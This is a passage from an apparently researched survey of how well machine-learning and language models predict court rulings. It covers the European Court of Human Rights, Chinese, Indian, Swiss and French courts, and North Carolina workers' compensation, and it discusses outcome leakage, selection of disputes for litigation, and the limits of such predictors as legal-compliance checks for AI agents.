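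The Court writes the section on the circumstances of the case as part of the judgment, when the judges already know the outcome and have decided which facts matter. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the wording might be tailored to the outcome. They used judgments because they had no access to the applications or the parties' written arguments, and they called the text a "crude" proxy for those documents. They also gave reasons to think the problem was limited. The Court usually relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear impartial, and the two sides seldom dispute the facts.

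The choice of facts can still reveal the result, and this leakage is harder to spot than a sentence announcing the verdict. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022), by Santosh T.Y.S.S. and colleagues, gives an example involving positive obligations, which are a state's duties to actively protect people. The Court may highlight the national authorities' failures if it is going to find a violation, or their efforts to bring national law into line with the Convention if it is not. Both accounts could be accurate, and a model could learn to tell them apart without knowing anything about positive obligations.

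### Later cases and judges' surnames

Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling repeated the exercise in 2020 with more cases and nine articles. They removed the Court's legal reasoning from the input because it sometimes states the outcome. In one judgment, for example, the Court begins a paragraph by recalling that it "has found a violation" of two articles. Their support vector machines were right in about 75% of cases, again on balanced samples.

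They then trained models on cases up to 2013 and tested them on later ones. For the three articles with enough cases, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, from 77% when old and new cases were mixed. Most of the drop was not due to the smaller amount of training data, because a model trained on an equally small mixture of years did almost as well as the original. The lowest scores came from a model trained on cases up to 2005 and tested on cases from 2016 and 2017, though it also had far fewer training cases. The ten-year gap reduced accuracy most for Article 8, which protects correspondence, among other things, and covers disputes that have changed with technology. The lower figures are the relevant ones for an AI agent, because it always acts after its predictor's training data ends.

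Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling also tested a model whose only input was the judges' surnames. It was right about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Who hears the case may strongly affect the outcome, but the surnames could also predict it for other reasons. The judge from the accused state always sits on the chamber, so the surnames indicate which state is accused, and some states lose much more often than others. Judges also serve for limited periods, so their names indicate roughly when the case was heard. The study recorded only how each chamber ruled, not how each judge voted. The Polish judge Lech Garlicki, for example, sat in 44 of the training cases on Article 13 (the right to an effective remedy), and the chamber found no violation in 38 of them, but he may have disagreed with some of those rulings.

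Chen objected that always guessing "violation" would have been more accurate than the models' 75%. That guess would be right in about 80% of the Court's actual cases, but in only 50% of the balanced samples used in the test, so the models had learned something from the text. If they recognized violations and non-violations equally well, however, they would still score 75% on the Court's actual cases, about five points below always guessing "violation". To do better, they would have to take the usual rate of violations into account, which they cannot learn from balanced samples.

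### Neural models and irrelevant clues

According to *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), Ilias Chalkidis, Ion Androutsopoulos and Nikolaos Aletras replaced word counts with neural networks in 2019, using a dataset of about 11,000 cases. Their best-known model, hierarchical BERT, builds on a language model that represents each word based on the words around it. Hierarchical BERT processes the numbered facts of a case one by one and then combines them, giving some more weight than others. The researchers trained it on cases up to 2013 and tested it on cases from 2014 to 2018.

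The model reached an F-score of 0.82 at telling cases with at least one violation from cases with none. An F-score combines precision, the share of a model's "violation" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of actual violations that it finds. The overall score averages the F-scores for "violation" and "no violation", so a model can't do well by always giving the more common answer. A later version, pre-trained on legal texts, reached 0.83. These results came from later cases, but the input was still the facts as stated in the final judgment.

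A good average score can also hide poor predictions of one type of outcome. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022), by Valvoda and colleagues, separates the claims that the Court accepts from those it rejects. A model of the kind then in use scored 75 out of 100 on accepted claims but only 10 on rejected ones. An agent relies on predictions of rejection whenever it goes ahead with an action, because it is assuming that a court would reject any claim against it.

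Neural models can also pick up clues with no legal relevance. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling had already found similar clues in their simpler model for Article 2, which protects the right to life. The phrase "the Chechen Republic" counted strongly toward a violation, and "Bosnia and Herzegovina" counted against one. Neither place name makes a killing lawful or unlawful, but both predict the outcome because of the kinds of cases that came from those places.

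Santosh and his colleagues call their approach "deconfounding". A confounder here is a feature that correlates with the outcome in past cases but is not a legal reason for it. They use legal expertise to identify such features, train the model not to rely on them, and compare the passages that influence its predictions with those that experts consider important.

Whether to remove these features depends on what the model is for. Chalkidis and his colleagues tested a version of their data without names and places, to keep the model from using demographic information. Medvedeva and colleagues kept the names. They argue that some countries are notorious for violating particular rights and that judges know this, so the names help in forecasting rulings. But the same information can mislead an agent that uses the model as a compliance oracle. Suppose a prison authority's agent asks whether it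 may hold four people in a small cell, and the model clears the plan for one country but rejects it for another because the second has a worse record. That is a reasonable forecast of litigation, but not an assessment of the cell. And if the plan is cleared because the first country usually wins, the prisoners there get less protection from the same rule.

### Forecasting the same cases from earlier documents

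Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling later proposed separate names for three tasks that researchers had all called prediction. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a text that contains it, such as a full judgment. Outcome-based judgment categorization means sorting published judgments by result after removing the passages that state it. Outcome forecasting means predicting a ruling from material that existed before it. The studies by Aletras and Chalkidis and their colleagues did categorization, as did the experiment with later cases, because they all used text from finished judgments. The model that used only surnames is a borderline case, because the judges' names can be known before the ruling, though not when someone is still deciding how to act.

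In a 2021 study, Medvedeva and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. They matched communicated cases with the judgments or admissibility decisions that followed, to test the same methods on the same cases at two stages. One set of models used the communicated cases, and the other used the facts from the final decisions. The training data always came from earlier years than the test data.

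The table below shows the share of cases each model got right. Always answering "violation" scores lower here than the 80% above because the researchers counted as non-violations the cases that the Court rejected on their merits.

| Year of ruling | Cases | Always "violation" | Support vector machine, communicated case | Hierarchical BERT, communicated case | Support vector machine, final facts | Hierarchical BERT, final facts |
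|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 519 | 60% | 68% | 68% | 78% | 84% |
| 2019 | 540 | 58% | 67% | 65% | 79% | 92% |
| 2020 | 509 | 67% | 65% | 62% | 62% | 56% |

In 2019, hierarchical BERT got 92% of cases right from the final facts but only 65% from the communicated cases. It was much better than the support vector machine at categorizing judgments, but no better at forecasting them. Its advantage in categorizing may have come largely from picking up traces of the outcome in the Court's wording.

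The results for 2020 don't fit this pattern. Scores on the final facts fell sharply, and no model beat the baseline using either document. The researchers checked the length and vocabulary of the documents, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, but found no explanation and treated the year as an anomaly. That is reasonable for comparing the two tasks, since the gap also appeared in 2016 and 2017. But anyone relying on the predictor in 2020 would have had no warning that it would fail.

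There are two possible reasons why the final facts are so much more useful, and neither would help an agent before it acts. One is leakage, because the Court writes the final facts with the outcome in mind. The other is that they contain more information, because the government has replied and the Court has looked at both sides, whereas a communicated case gives only the applicant's version. When Medvedeva and her colleagues trimmed the final facts to the length of the communicated cases, the support vector machine did about as well as before, so the extra length doesn't explain the difference. They concluded that the ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. But the trimmed text still included what the Court had learned from the government, so the test can't separate the two reasons.

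The forecasts show some skill. In 2019 the support vector machine beat the baseline by about nine points over 540 cases, which is unlikely to be luck. But the model's errors matter more than its average accuracy. When it predicted "no violation" that year, the Court found a violation 38% of the time, compared with 58% across all the test cases. If a government agent had acted on the model's answers, more than a third of its clearances would have been false.

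Some of these errors depend on what the researchers counted as a violation. They labeled a case a violation if the Court found a breach of any article, even if it rejected the applicant's other complaints. Other choices would be defensible, and *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) finds that how researchers construct such labels changes the behavior of a classifier of Strasbourg cases. An agent needs an answer about one particular action, which a label for the whole case may not provide.

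Members of the same group had already put a forecasting system online in 2020. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes the website, which predicts rulings from communicated cases and shows its predictions next to the Court's actual decisions. Later papers put its accuracy at about 70% or 75%. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns that the predictions rely on a partial account of each case and could lead lawyers to base their strategy on something other than the case's legal merits.

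The site is closer to a real test than most published research, because anyone can compare its forecasts with the rulings that follow. But it still needs a document that the Court writes after someone has complained. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that even applicants can't use such a system to decide whether to apply, although it might help them decide whether to settle. An official considering a new policy would have to write a similar document without the Court's help, and the forecasts might well be worse.

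### How few studies forecast

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years that claimed to predict court decisions, at least 27 of them about the European Court of Human Rights. Only 12 of the 171, or about 7%, used data that existed before the judgment, and only seven of these used text. Another three might qualify, but their data were private.

Many papers report accuracy above 90%, including one at 98% for the Strasbourg court, but the 12 that used suitable data report between 56% and 79%. Only the 2020 forecasting system exceeded 70% among those using text. The comparison is rough because these studies cover different courts, but it agrees with the 2021 experiment, in which the cases were the same.

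Medvedeva and McBride explain why the facts in a judgment can't replace the facts a lawyer has beforehand. The parties revise their accounts in response to each other, and witnesses may change their evidence at a hearing. The court then settles disputed points and leaves out what it considers irrelevant. They accept that judgments can be useful for training, as long as the test uses only material from before the decision. In their view, the most reliable test would be to collect forecasts for pending cases and wait for the rulings.

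The popular benchmarks don't meet that standard. LexGLUE, a collection of legal tasks, includes Strasbourg cases, but it takes the facts from judgments. A more recent benchmark, *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), covers the compensation the Court awards for non-financial harm. It separates the text in each judgment that a model may use from the text that would reveal the answer. This removes the most obvious leakage, but the Court still wrote all the text the model may use.

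### A reasoning model on free expression

Newer language models can write out a legal argument before giving a verdict. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (August 2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues tested whether this helps. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 30 recent Strasbourg cases on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, and reported scores for 22 of them.

The Court normally decides Article 10 cases in four steps:

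1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety or protecting someone's reputation?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to that aim?

The model worked with three sets of instructions. The first was only to assess the facts and make a prediction. The second, prepared with a legal expert, spelled out the four steps. For the third, the model read the Court's guide to Article 10, worked out a method from it, and applied that method.

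The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82% of cases with the basic prompt and 77% with each of the two more detailed prompts. The Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have matched the detailed prompts. The basic prompt did better by a single case. The test provides no evidence that GPT-5.4 had any predictive skill, though it was too small to rule that out. Raina and his colleagues note that the model tended to predict violations, which in practice would mean misjudging cases where a restriction on speech was justified.

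This was also an easier test than a real forecast. The facts and the relevant national law came from the final judgments and averaged about 5,000 words per case. The model also received a list of the earlier rulings that the Court cited in its reasoning, which could hint at how the Court had approached the case. The model's training data ran to the end of August 2025 and the cases dated from April 2025 onward, so the data might have included some of the outcomes. Even with these advantages, the model did not clearly beat the baseline.

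Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law rated the model's arguments under an expert's supervision. They compared each argument with the Court's own reasoning and scored each step from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, or 0 if it was missing. The average score was 3.95 with the basic instructions, 4.22 with the guide and 4.45 with the expert's steps. The model almost always included all four steps, even without being told to.

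The students gave almost the same average score to arguments that ended in a correct prediction (4.27) and those that ended in a wrong one (4.20). Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of legal reasoning. The evidence is limited because few predictions were wrong and most ratings were near the top of the scale. But it suggests that someone reviewing an agent's decision shouldn't trust its forecast just because the argument covers everything a lawyer would expect.

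The result for the expert's instructions is hard to interpret because the version printed in the paper's appendix reverses the Court's rule in the last step. It tells the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary, and no violation if it wasn't. If GPT-5.4 received this wording, its 77% may reflect how far it ignored the instruction. The result for the guide does not have this problem, because the method that the model derived from it states the rule correctly.

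The ratings can miss errors such as those GPT-5.4 made in *Tergek v. Türkiye*. A prison had withheld letters to a prisoner because they contained pages printed from the internet. The prisoner said these were physiotherapy exercises for an injured ankle and material for a course in real-estate management. Given the expert's instructions, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful. Under those instructions, it should then have predicted a violation, but it continued to the next step. It also relied on a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court later rejected.

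The Strasbourg court spent little time on whether the prison's decision had a legal basis because the two sides agreed that it did. They said so in their submissions, which the model had not seen. The court then accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages, and found the restriction proportionate. The model missed this practical point, and the students gave it a low score for that step.

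Raina and his colleagues also had three other language models rate the arguments. The models' ratings agreed with each other more than the students' did, but their scores for comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A developer who used one model to check another's legal reasoning could therefore get consistent ratings that differ from a trained person's.

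Another problem is that the written argument the students rated may not be what led GPT-5.4 to its prediction. The model generated between about 1,700 and 3,600 tokens (short pieces of text) of internal reasoning per case, depending on the instructions, and OpenAI does not release that reasoning. If an agent refused an order because of such a forecast, the user would get an explanation but could not tell whether it gave the real reason for the forecast.

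## Predicting trial courts, appeal courts and tribunals

When an AI agent hires a contractor, disputes an invoice or turns down an insurance claim, most of the legal questions would be decided by ordinary courts, tax authorities and specialized commissions, and rarely by the US Supreme Court or the European Court of Human Rights. Researchers have built predictors for many of these lower courts and agencies, but mostly for those that publish their decisions in bulk, so the evidence is much better for Chinese criminal trials than for American contract disputes.

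Zambrano lists the scores of more than two dozen predictors for courts other than those two. The scores range from below 40% to 99%, and much of the difference comes from what the models had to predict and what text they could read.

### Chinese criminal judgments

One of the largest collections, CAIL2018, comes from a Chinese competition called the Challenge on AI and Law. It contains 2.6 million criminal cases published by China's Supreme People's Court. A model uses the facts of a case, as the judgment describes them, to predict the applicable articles of law, the charge and the sentence.

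Models predict charges more accurately than sentences. In 2021 Qian Dong and Shuzi Niu trained one of the best models on a large version of the data. According to Zambrano, it predicted the right charge in 97.9% of cases and the right sentence in 64.7%. On a smaller version, the figures were 89.1% and 43.8%. A description of someone pocketing a phone in a shop points clearly to theft, but the sentence also depends on factors such as the phone's value and the thief's record. Judges also write the description of the facts after prosecutors have chosen the charge, so they probably stress whatever the charge requires.

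A model can predict most charges correctly and still fail on rare ones. A 2018 model by Haoxi Zhong and colleagues got 94.9% of charges right in another set of Chinese judgments, but its F-score was 49 out of 100. The F-score presumably gives rare charges as much weight as common ones, so the model must have done badly on many of the rare ones. If an AI agent commits a crime, the crime is more likely to be an unusual one, such as illegally obtaining data, than a common one, such as shoplifting.

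A bigger problem for a compliance oracle is that the data contain almost no acquittals, because Chinese courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a thousand. A model trained on these cases learns to predict which crime a defendant committed, not whether the conduct was a crime. Given a description of a lawful purchase, it would still output a charge.

Some researchers have made this worse by the way they label outcomes. In a Taiwanese study, Yi-Ting Peng and Chin-Laung Lei sorted outcomes into three groups, the first of which ran from acquittal to just under four months in prison. Their model chose the right group 81% of the time, but it could do so without distinguishing acquittals from short prison sentences. Zambrano suggests predicting guilt first, and then predicting sentence length only for those found guilty. An agent needs the prediction of guilt, which this line of research has mostly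 skipped.

### Appeal courts in India, Switzerland and France

In 2021, Vijit Malik and colleagues released the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), which contains about 35,000 cases from India's Supreme Court. They removed the final decision from each judgment and trained models to predict it from the rest. Their best model was right in 78% of cases, compared with the 59% of the collection that had the more common outcome. Legal experts who read a sample of the same texts got 94% right.

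The texts still contained the judges' discussion of the arguments, so that gap reflects the experts' greater skill at inferring a ruling from the judge's reasoning rather than a large human advantage at forecasting. Today's language models read far better than the 2021 models did and may have closed most of the gap. An agent would gain little from that, because it has to act before a judge has written any reasoning.

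Joel Niklaus and colleagues designed a stricter test with 85,000 cases from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, in German, French and Italian. Their models read only the facts section of each judgment, and the test cases came from later years than the training cases. The court dismissed 77% of the appeals. The best-known result is an F-score of 68.5, averaged over dismissals and successful appeals. Always answering "dismissed" would score about 43.5, so the model had learned something about which appeals succeed. It wasn't a true forecast, though, because the court wrote the facts section as part of its judgment.

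In 2017 Octavia-Maria Sulea and colleagues reported accuracies of 97% and 98.6% for models tested on rulings of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Zambrano, who teaches law in Nîmes, explains that this court drafts its rulings using strict formulas. When it rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the losing side's argument with *alors selon le moyen que* ("whereas, according to the ground of appeal"). When it overturns the lower court, it writes only *alors que* ("whereas"). A model that counts phrases can therefore identify the result without learning any law.

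### When the model knows the judge

Lower courts have many judges, and usually one judge or a small panel decides a case. If judges decide similar cases differently, a predictor should be more accurate when its input includes who is deciding. Zambrano tested this on French appeal court rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. He chose this area because the law gives judges a lot of freedom. The French Civil Code lists factors that a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but does not rank them.

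Zambrano's data covered 18,937 children in 10,306 cases. The children went to live with their mother in 67% of the rulings, with their father in 22%, and alternately with each parent in the rest. He used a language model, Llama 3.3, to extract facts from each judgment, including what each parent had asked for, any history of abuse, and whether a parent lived near the school. He then used these facts to train a separate conventional classifier on the rulings of each of 13 presiding judges, and a pooled one on the rulings of all the other judges.

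The pooled model's best accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 68% for always answering "mother". With random forests, all thirteen individual models beat the pooled model on their own judge's cases, by an average of about five points on the F-score. Nine of the thirteen did so with each of two other methods. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity measurably affects the outcome.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Each judge's test set contained only 62 to 165 rulings. The highest score, an F-score of 92.9 for a judge in Lyon, came from predicting 60 of 63 rulings correctly. In a second run, with a different mix of training cases, the same method predicted 57 correctly and did slightly worse than the pooled model.

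The individual models may also have had an unfair advantage because many cases involved several children, and siblings usually get the same ruling. Zambrano does not say he kept siblings together when he divided the rulings into training and test sets. A judge's own model may therefore have trained on the ruling for a sibling of a child in its test set. The pooled model could not have, because it trained only on other judges' cases.

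Some of the models also accurately predicted the rulings of judges they were not trained on. The random forest trained on a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92 on the cases of a judge in Réunion, an island in the Indian Ocean, while the model trained on the Réunion judge's own rulings scored 85. This should not happen if each judge follows a very personal pattern. Judges probably do differ, but with so few cases it is hard to say by how much.

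In asylum cases, Claire Barale, Michael Rovatsos and Nehal Bhuta found in 2025 that the judge's identity and the hearing date predicted who received asylum better than the legal grounds did. Their model's F-score rose from 89.8 on all cases to 93.8 on the cases of six judges, three who often granted asylum and three who rarely or never did. Part of that rise was inevitable, because they had picked these judges for their consistency. Location also matters. Yuzhong Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each Chinese province's criminal judgments, and the models gave different sentences for the same cases.

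An agent usually can't use any of this, because nobody knows which judge will hear a dispute that hasn't happened yet. Suppose one judge would rule against a plan with 90% probability and another with 30%, and each is equally likely to get the case. The right forecast is 60% until a judge is assigned. Even a predictor that knew both judges perfectly could not do better, so differences between judges limit how certain an agent can be.

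In France, building such a predictor may also be a crime. Since 2019, French law has prohibited reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behavior, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Zambrano replaced the names with random dictionary words and processed them separately from the outcomes to stay within the law.

His most useful result for an agent is that the models relied far more on what the parents had requested and where the child wanted to live than on any other facts. Removing this information lowered the pooled random forest's F-score from 79 to 61, while removing everything about the parents' behavior made almost no difference. French judges may rule only on what the parties ask for, so the requests narrow the possible outcomes. But the parties make these requests in a lawsuit, so an agent that is still deciding what to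 do would have to guess what the other side will ask for.

### Workers' compensation before and after the hearing

Another study compares how well a predictor does with the information available early and late in a dispute. Workers' compensation is insurance that pays US employees for injuries at work, whoever was at fault. If the employer's insurer denies a claim in North Carolina, the worker can take it to the state's Industrial Commission. An official called a deputy commissioner hears witnesses and writes a decision that lists the issues to be resolved, the findings of fact, the legal conclusions and the award.

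Manathunga and Doan (2026), in *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, used these decisions to test how well eight models, from GPT-3.5 to o4-mini, could predict whether the worker won. In one test the models received only the issues, which usually took up a few lines. In the other they received the findings of fact, typically more than ten times as long.

The eight models averaged 51% accuracy when given only the issues. None reached the 63% that always predicting a win for the worker would have scored. Many of the errors came from defaulting to the less common outcome, with Gemini 2.0 Flash predicting a loss for the worker in about 97% of cases. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash ranged from 38% to 65% across 17 versions, as it switched between mostly predicting losses and mostly predicting wins. Conventional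 classifiers trained on other decisions of the commission did better, at up to 69%, partly because they had learned how often workers win.

With the findings of fact, the language models averaged 84%, against a baseline of 64%. The best, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached 87%, while the conventional classifiers managed at most 77%. The language models could clearly interpret the documents, but the deputy commissioner had already settled most of the dispute. For example, one finding reports a doctor's opinion that the lumps on a worker's hands had nothing to do with the accident, which makes the ruling on the lumps easy to predict.

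Manathunga and Doan assume that both sides could know these facts in advance, though they acknowledge that establishing them usually takes testimony at the hearing. They suggest that an insurer could use the models to decide whether to fight a claim. Suppose an insurer's agent automatically denied every claim that the DeepSeek model predicted the worker would lose. Based on the model's error rates, workers would have won about 23% of the denied claims if the model had been given the findings of fact. If it had been given only the issues, they would have won about 61%, barely less than the 63% of all workers who won.

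These results have two other weaknesses. Many workers got part of what they asked for, so deciding who had won sometimes took judgment. The models may also have seen some of the cases in training. Manathunga and Doan removed names and dates and found that two of the models could not identify the cases, which is reassuring, but their data included no cases from after the models' training ended. All eight models are now out of date, and newer ones might make better guesses from the issues, but they would still have only a few lines to work with.

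### Employee or contractor

The most promising predictors for an agent may be ones that answer a single narrow question. Three law professors at the University of Toronto, Benjamin Alarie, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon, applied machine learning to recurring questions in tax law. One is whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, which determines who must pay certain taxes and contributions. A business has to answer this when it hires someone, usually long before any dispute.

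Canadian courts look at a fairly stable list of factors, such as who controls the work, who owns the equipment, and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss. The user answers questions about these factors, and the software returns a probability based on how courts decided earlier cases. An agent about to hire a freelancer knows most of the answers and can change some of them by changing the contract.

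The professors also founded Blue J, which sells the software to tax advisers. Blue J has advertised an accuracy of over 90%, but that is the seller's own figure, and a buyer would also need to know the baseline and the dates of the test cases to judge it.

### The scores side by side

None of the tests in this table was a true forecast. The test that used only the issues in the workers' compensation cases came closest, because before the hearing both sides know roughly what they disagree about.

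| Court and question | What the model read | Baseline | Score | A true forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese criminal courts, charge | Facts in the judgment | – | 98% | No |
| Chinese criminal courts, sentence | Facts in the judgment | – | 65% | No |
| Indian Supreme Court, outcome of the case | Judgment without the decision | 59% | 78% (experts 94%) | No |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, outcome of the appeal | Facts in the judgment | F-score of about 43.5 | F-score of 68.5 | No, but tested on later cases |
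| French appeal courts, child's residence | Facts extracted from the judgment | 68% | 87.5% (pooled model) | No |
| North Carolina Industrial Commission, who won | Issues listed in the decision | 63% | 51% (language models), 69% (best classifier) | Nearly |
| North Carolina Industrial Commission, who won | Findings of fact | 64% | 84% (language models), 77% (best classifier) | No |

### What makes an area of law predictable

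Rulings are easier to predict when the same situation comes up many times. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), whose *DRAssist* system is meant to assist human adjudicators, point out that in many disputes one side is always the same kind of organization, such as an insurer, a bank or a tax authority. The contracts and complaints tend to look alike, so a predictor can find close matches among past cases. A dispute over a new kind of software agent has few or no close matches.

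Prediction is also easier when a few factors decide the case, as in disputes over internet domain names. The owner of the trademark Groupon, for example, might object to somebody else registering ggroupon.com. The main questions are whether the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, whether the domain's holder has a legitimate interest in it, and whether the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles many of these disputes, publishes its decisions, and one research group collected 31,013 of them, which gives a predictor many examples to learn from.

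A case can be hard to predict even when the law is simple, as an Indian insurance dispute described by Pawar and colleagues shows. A man insured his vehicle on December 19, 2002, and reported it stolen four days later. The insurer said the theft had taken place on December 18, before the policy began. The case clearly depended on the date of the theft, yet a district commission told the owner to go to a civil court, while a state commission ordered the insurer to pay. The national commission upheld the order to pay because the police had investigated and confirmed the owner's account.

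An agent knows some facts that a court would have to establish, such as what it is about to do and why. It doesn't know what evidence will exist later or whom the court will believe. If a predictor is given the agent's account as established fact, its predictions will seem more certain than they should.

An agent may need a predictor least in the most predictable areas of law. If three or four factors decide nearly every case, a lawyer can write them down as a checklist that the agent's overseers can read and correct. A predictor is more useful when the factors conflict, but past decisions give the least guidance in those cases.

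### Missing rulings, settlements and juries

All of these predictors learn from written, published decisions, which are a small part of what courts do. French courts decide about 100,000 disputes a year over where children should live. Zambrano collected 10,528 appeal decisions over eleven years, or about 1% of that number per year. He used a large database of appeal rulings but could not guarantee that it was complete. Many trial judges elsewhere issue short orders without reasons or announce their decisions aloud, and these are hard to use as training data even when they are public.

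Settlements leave even less of a record. If an insurer pays an injured worker before the hearing, the Industrial Commission has no contested decision to publish, and a researcher cannot tell who would have won. Many complaints never become formal disputes. Pawar and colleagues describe a study of an online retailer in which customers escalated only about 21,000 of roughly a million customer-service conversations to formal complaints with the authorities.

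Juries are a particular problem in the United States, where they can decide many claims over contracts, injuries and fraud. A jury usually gives a verdict without explaining it, so a model has no findings of fact to read. Zambrano could study hundreds of rulings by the same judge, but a jury disbands after its trial, so it has no such record. A predictor trained on judges' decisions would have to assume that jurors will react to the evidence much as a judge would.

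## From decided cases to actions nobody has sued over

The record that predictors learn from has gaps beyond settlements and jury verdicts. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (Siegelman and Donohue, 1990) examined 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed in the federal trial court for northern Illinois between 1972 and 1986. About 80% produced no published opinion, even counting everything in LEXIS, a large legal database. The filed cases were themselves a small fraction of the underlying disputes. People who say they have experienced job discrimination are less likely to complain, see a lawyer or sue than people with almost any other kind of grievance.

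When an agent checks an action in advance, nobody has noticed the action yet, let alone sued over it. A predictor's accuracy on decided cases may not carry over to such actions, because courts don't decide a random sample of everything people do. The best-known explanation of why they don't comes from economics.

### Why clear cases settle

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that people tend to settle clear cases and fight over close ones. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model behind this claim:

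1. Every dispute has a place on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. In an accident case, the line would measure carelessness.
2. A point on the line marks the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case beyond that point and loses every case short of it.
3. Both sides know the standard, but each can only estimate where their own case lies. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve.
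4. Each side turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win.
5. They go to trial if the plaintiff's probability exceeds the defendant's by more than a certain amount: the extra cost of a trial over a settlement, for both sides together, divided by the damages at stake. Otherwise they settle.

Suppose a pedestrian claims $100,000 from a delivery company. A trial would cost each side $10,000 and settling costs nothing, so they go to trial only if the pedestrian's estimate of her chance of winning is more than 20 points higher than the company's. She estimates that the case falls exactly on the legal standard, which gives her a 50% chance. The company estimates that the case is one standard deviation more favorable to itself, which gives her a 16% chance. She won't accept less than $40,000, the amount she expects from a trial after costs, and the company won't pay more than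 $26,000, so they go to trial.

Now suppose the driver ran a red light in front of witnesses. The two sides still disagree by one standard deviation about how careless he was, but both estimates are far beyond the legal standard. The pedestrian puts her chance of winning at 99.9%, and the company puts it at 97.8%. Both sides prefer any payment between $89,900 and $107,800 to a trial, so they settle.

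As both sides get better at estimating the outcome, the cases they disagree about enough to take to trial lie closer to the legal standard. These cases fall about equally on either side of it, so the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% wherever the standard is. This result requires both sides to have equal amounts at stake.

### How well the theory holds up

Klerman and Lee find strong evidence that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, but only weak evidence for the 50% prediction. An estimated two thirds of US cases settle. Priest and Klein thought about 99% did, because only 1% reached trial, but judges end many cases before trial. Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995) found win rates close to 50% where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, and widely varying rates where more did.

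Selection can also skew decided cases in either direction. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review medical malpractice claims, including ones that had settled. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others, so the trials overrepresented doctors who had made no mistake. Klerman found the opposite in private criminal prosecutions from the 13th century, when judges began to take jury verdicts even in cases the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled, compared with 37% in those that had.

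Helland, Klerman and Lee, in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), found that settlements and trial awards in New York City looked similar after accounting for the chance of losing. They conclude that selection there may be small or absent, though models with selection can also fit the data. A developer therefore can't use one standard adjustment to correct a predictor for selection.

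### Ordinary lawsuits, including those that settle

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. They trained a model on the earliest 80% and tested it on the rest. Each time someone filed a document, the model forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was already on the record. 61% of the forecasts were correct, compared with 45% for always answering "settlement". When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it did so for only about one document in twenty.

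The results only partly fit Priest and Klein's account. Only about a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share was more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third for the least certain forecasts. Lera and colleagues suggest that defendants who are sure to lose may not contest the case, and that courts may dismiss weak claims. They add that part of the pattern comes from their measure, because a nearly certain forecast is usually a forecast of a win or a loss rather than a settlement.

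Court records therefore contain clear cases, but some are of little use to an agent. If a plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded, the agent may learn little from the judgment about which actions are legal.

Business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest to predict, and cases with a company on either side were harder than those between individuals. A company's agent would be most likely to cause these kinds of disputes. More encouragingly, when Lera and colleagues compared cases of similar length, forecasts did not become more certain as documents accumulated. Having to ask for a forecast early may therefore be less of a disadvantage than one would expect, although even the first document in a lawsuit is written only once somebody sues.

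### A second filter at the Supreme Court

After parties decide which disputes to pursue, the US Supreme Court selects which of those to hear. In its 2024 term it received 3,856 filings and heard argument in 73 cases, about one for every 53 filings, according to the blog Wichita Liberty's summary of the Chief Justice's *2025 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*.

Stiglitz used his model's forecasts for that term to test Priest and Klein's theory. Earlier tests relied on win rates, which can mislead. If half of all plaintiffs were certain to win and the other half certain to lose, the win rate would be 50% with no close cases. Probabilities for individual cases can distinguish that situation from one in which most cases are close. The average forecast was a 65% chance of reversal, most forecasts were near the middle, and very few appeals looked hopeless. Stiglitz concludes that the forecasts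 largely support the theory, and that the average is above 50% because the justices prefer to take cases they want to reverse.

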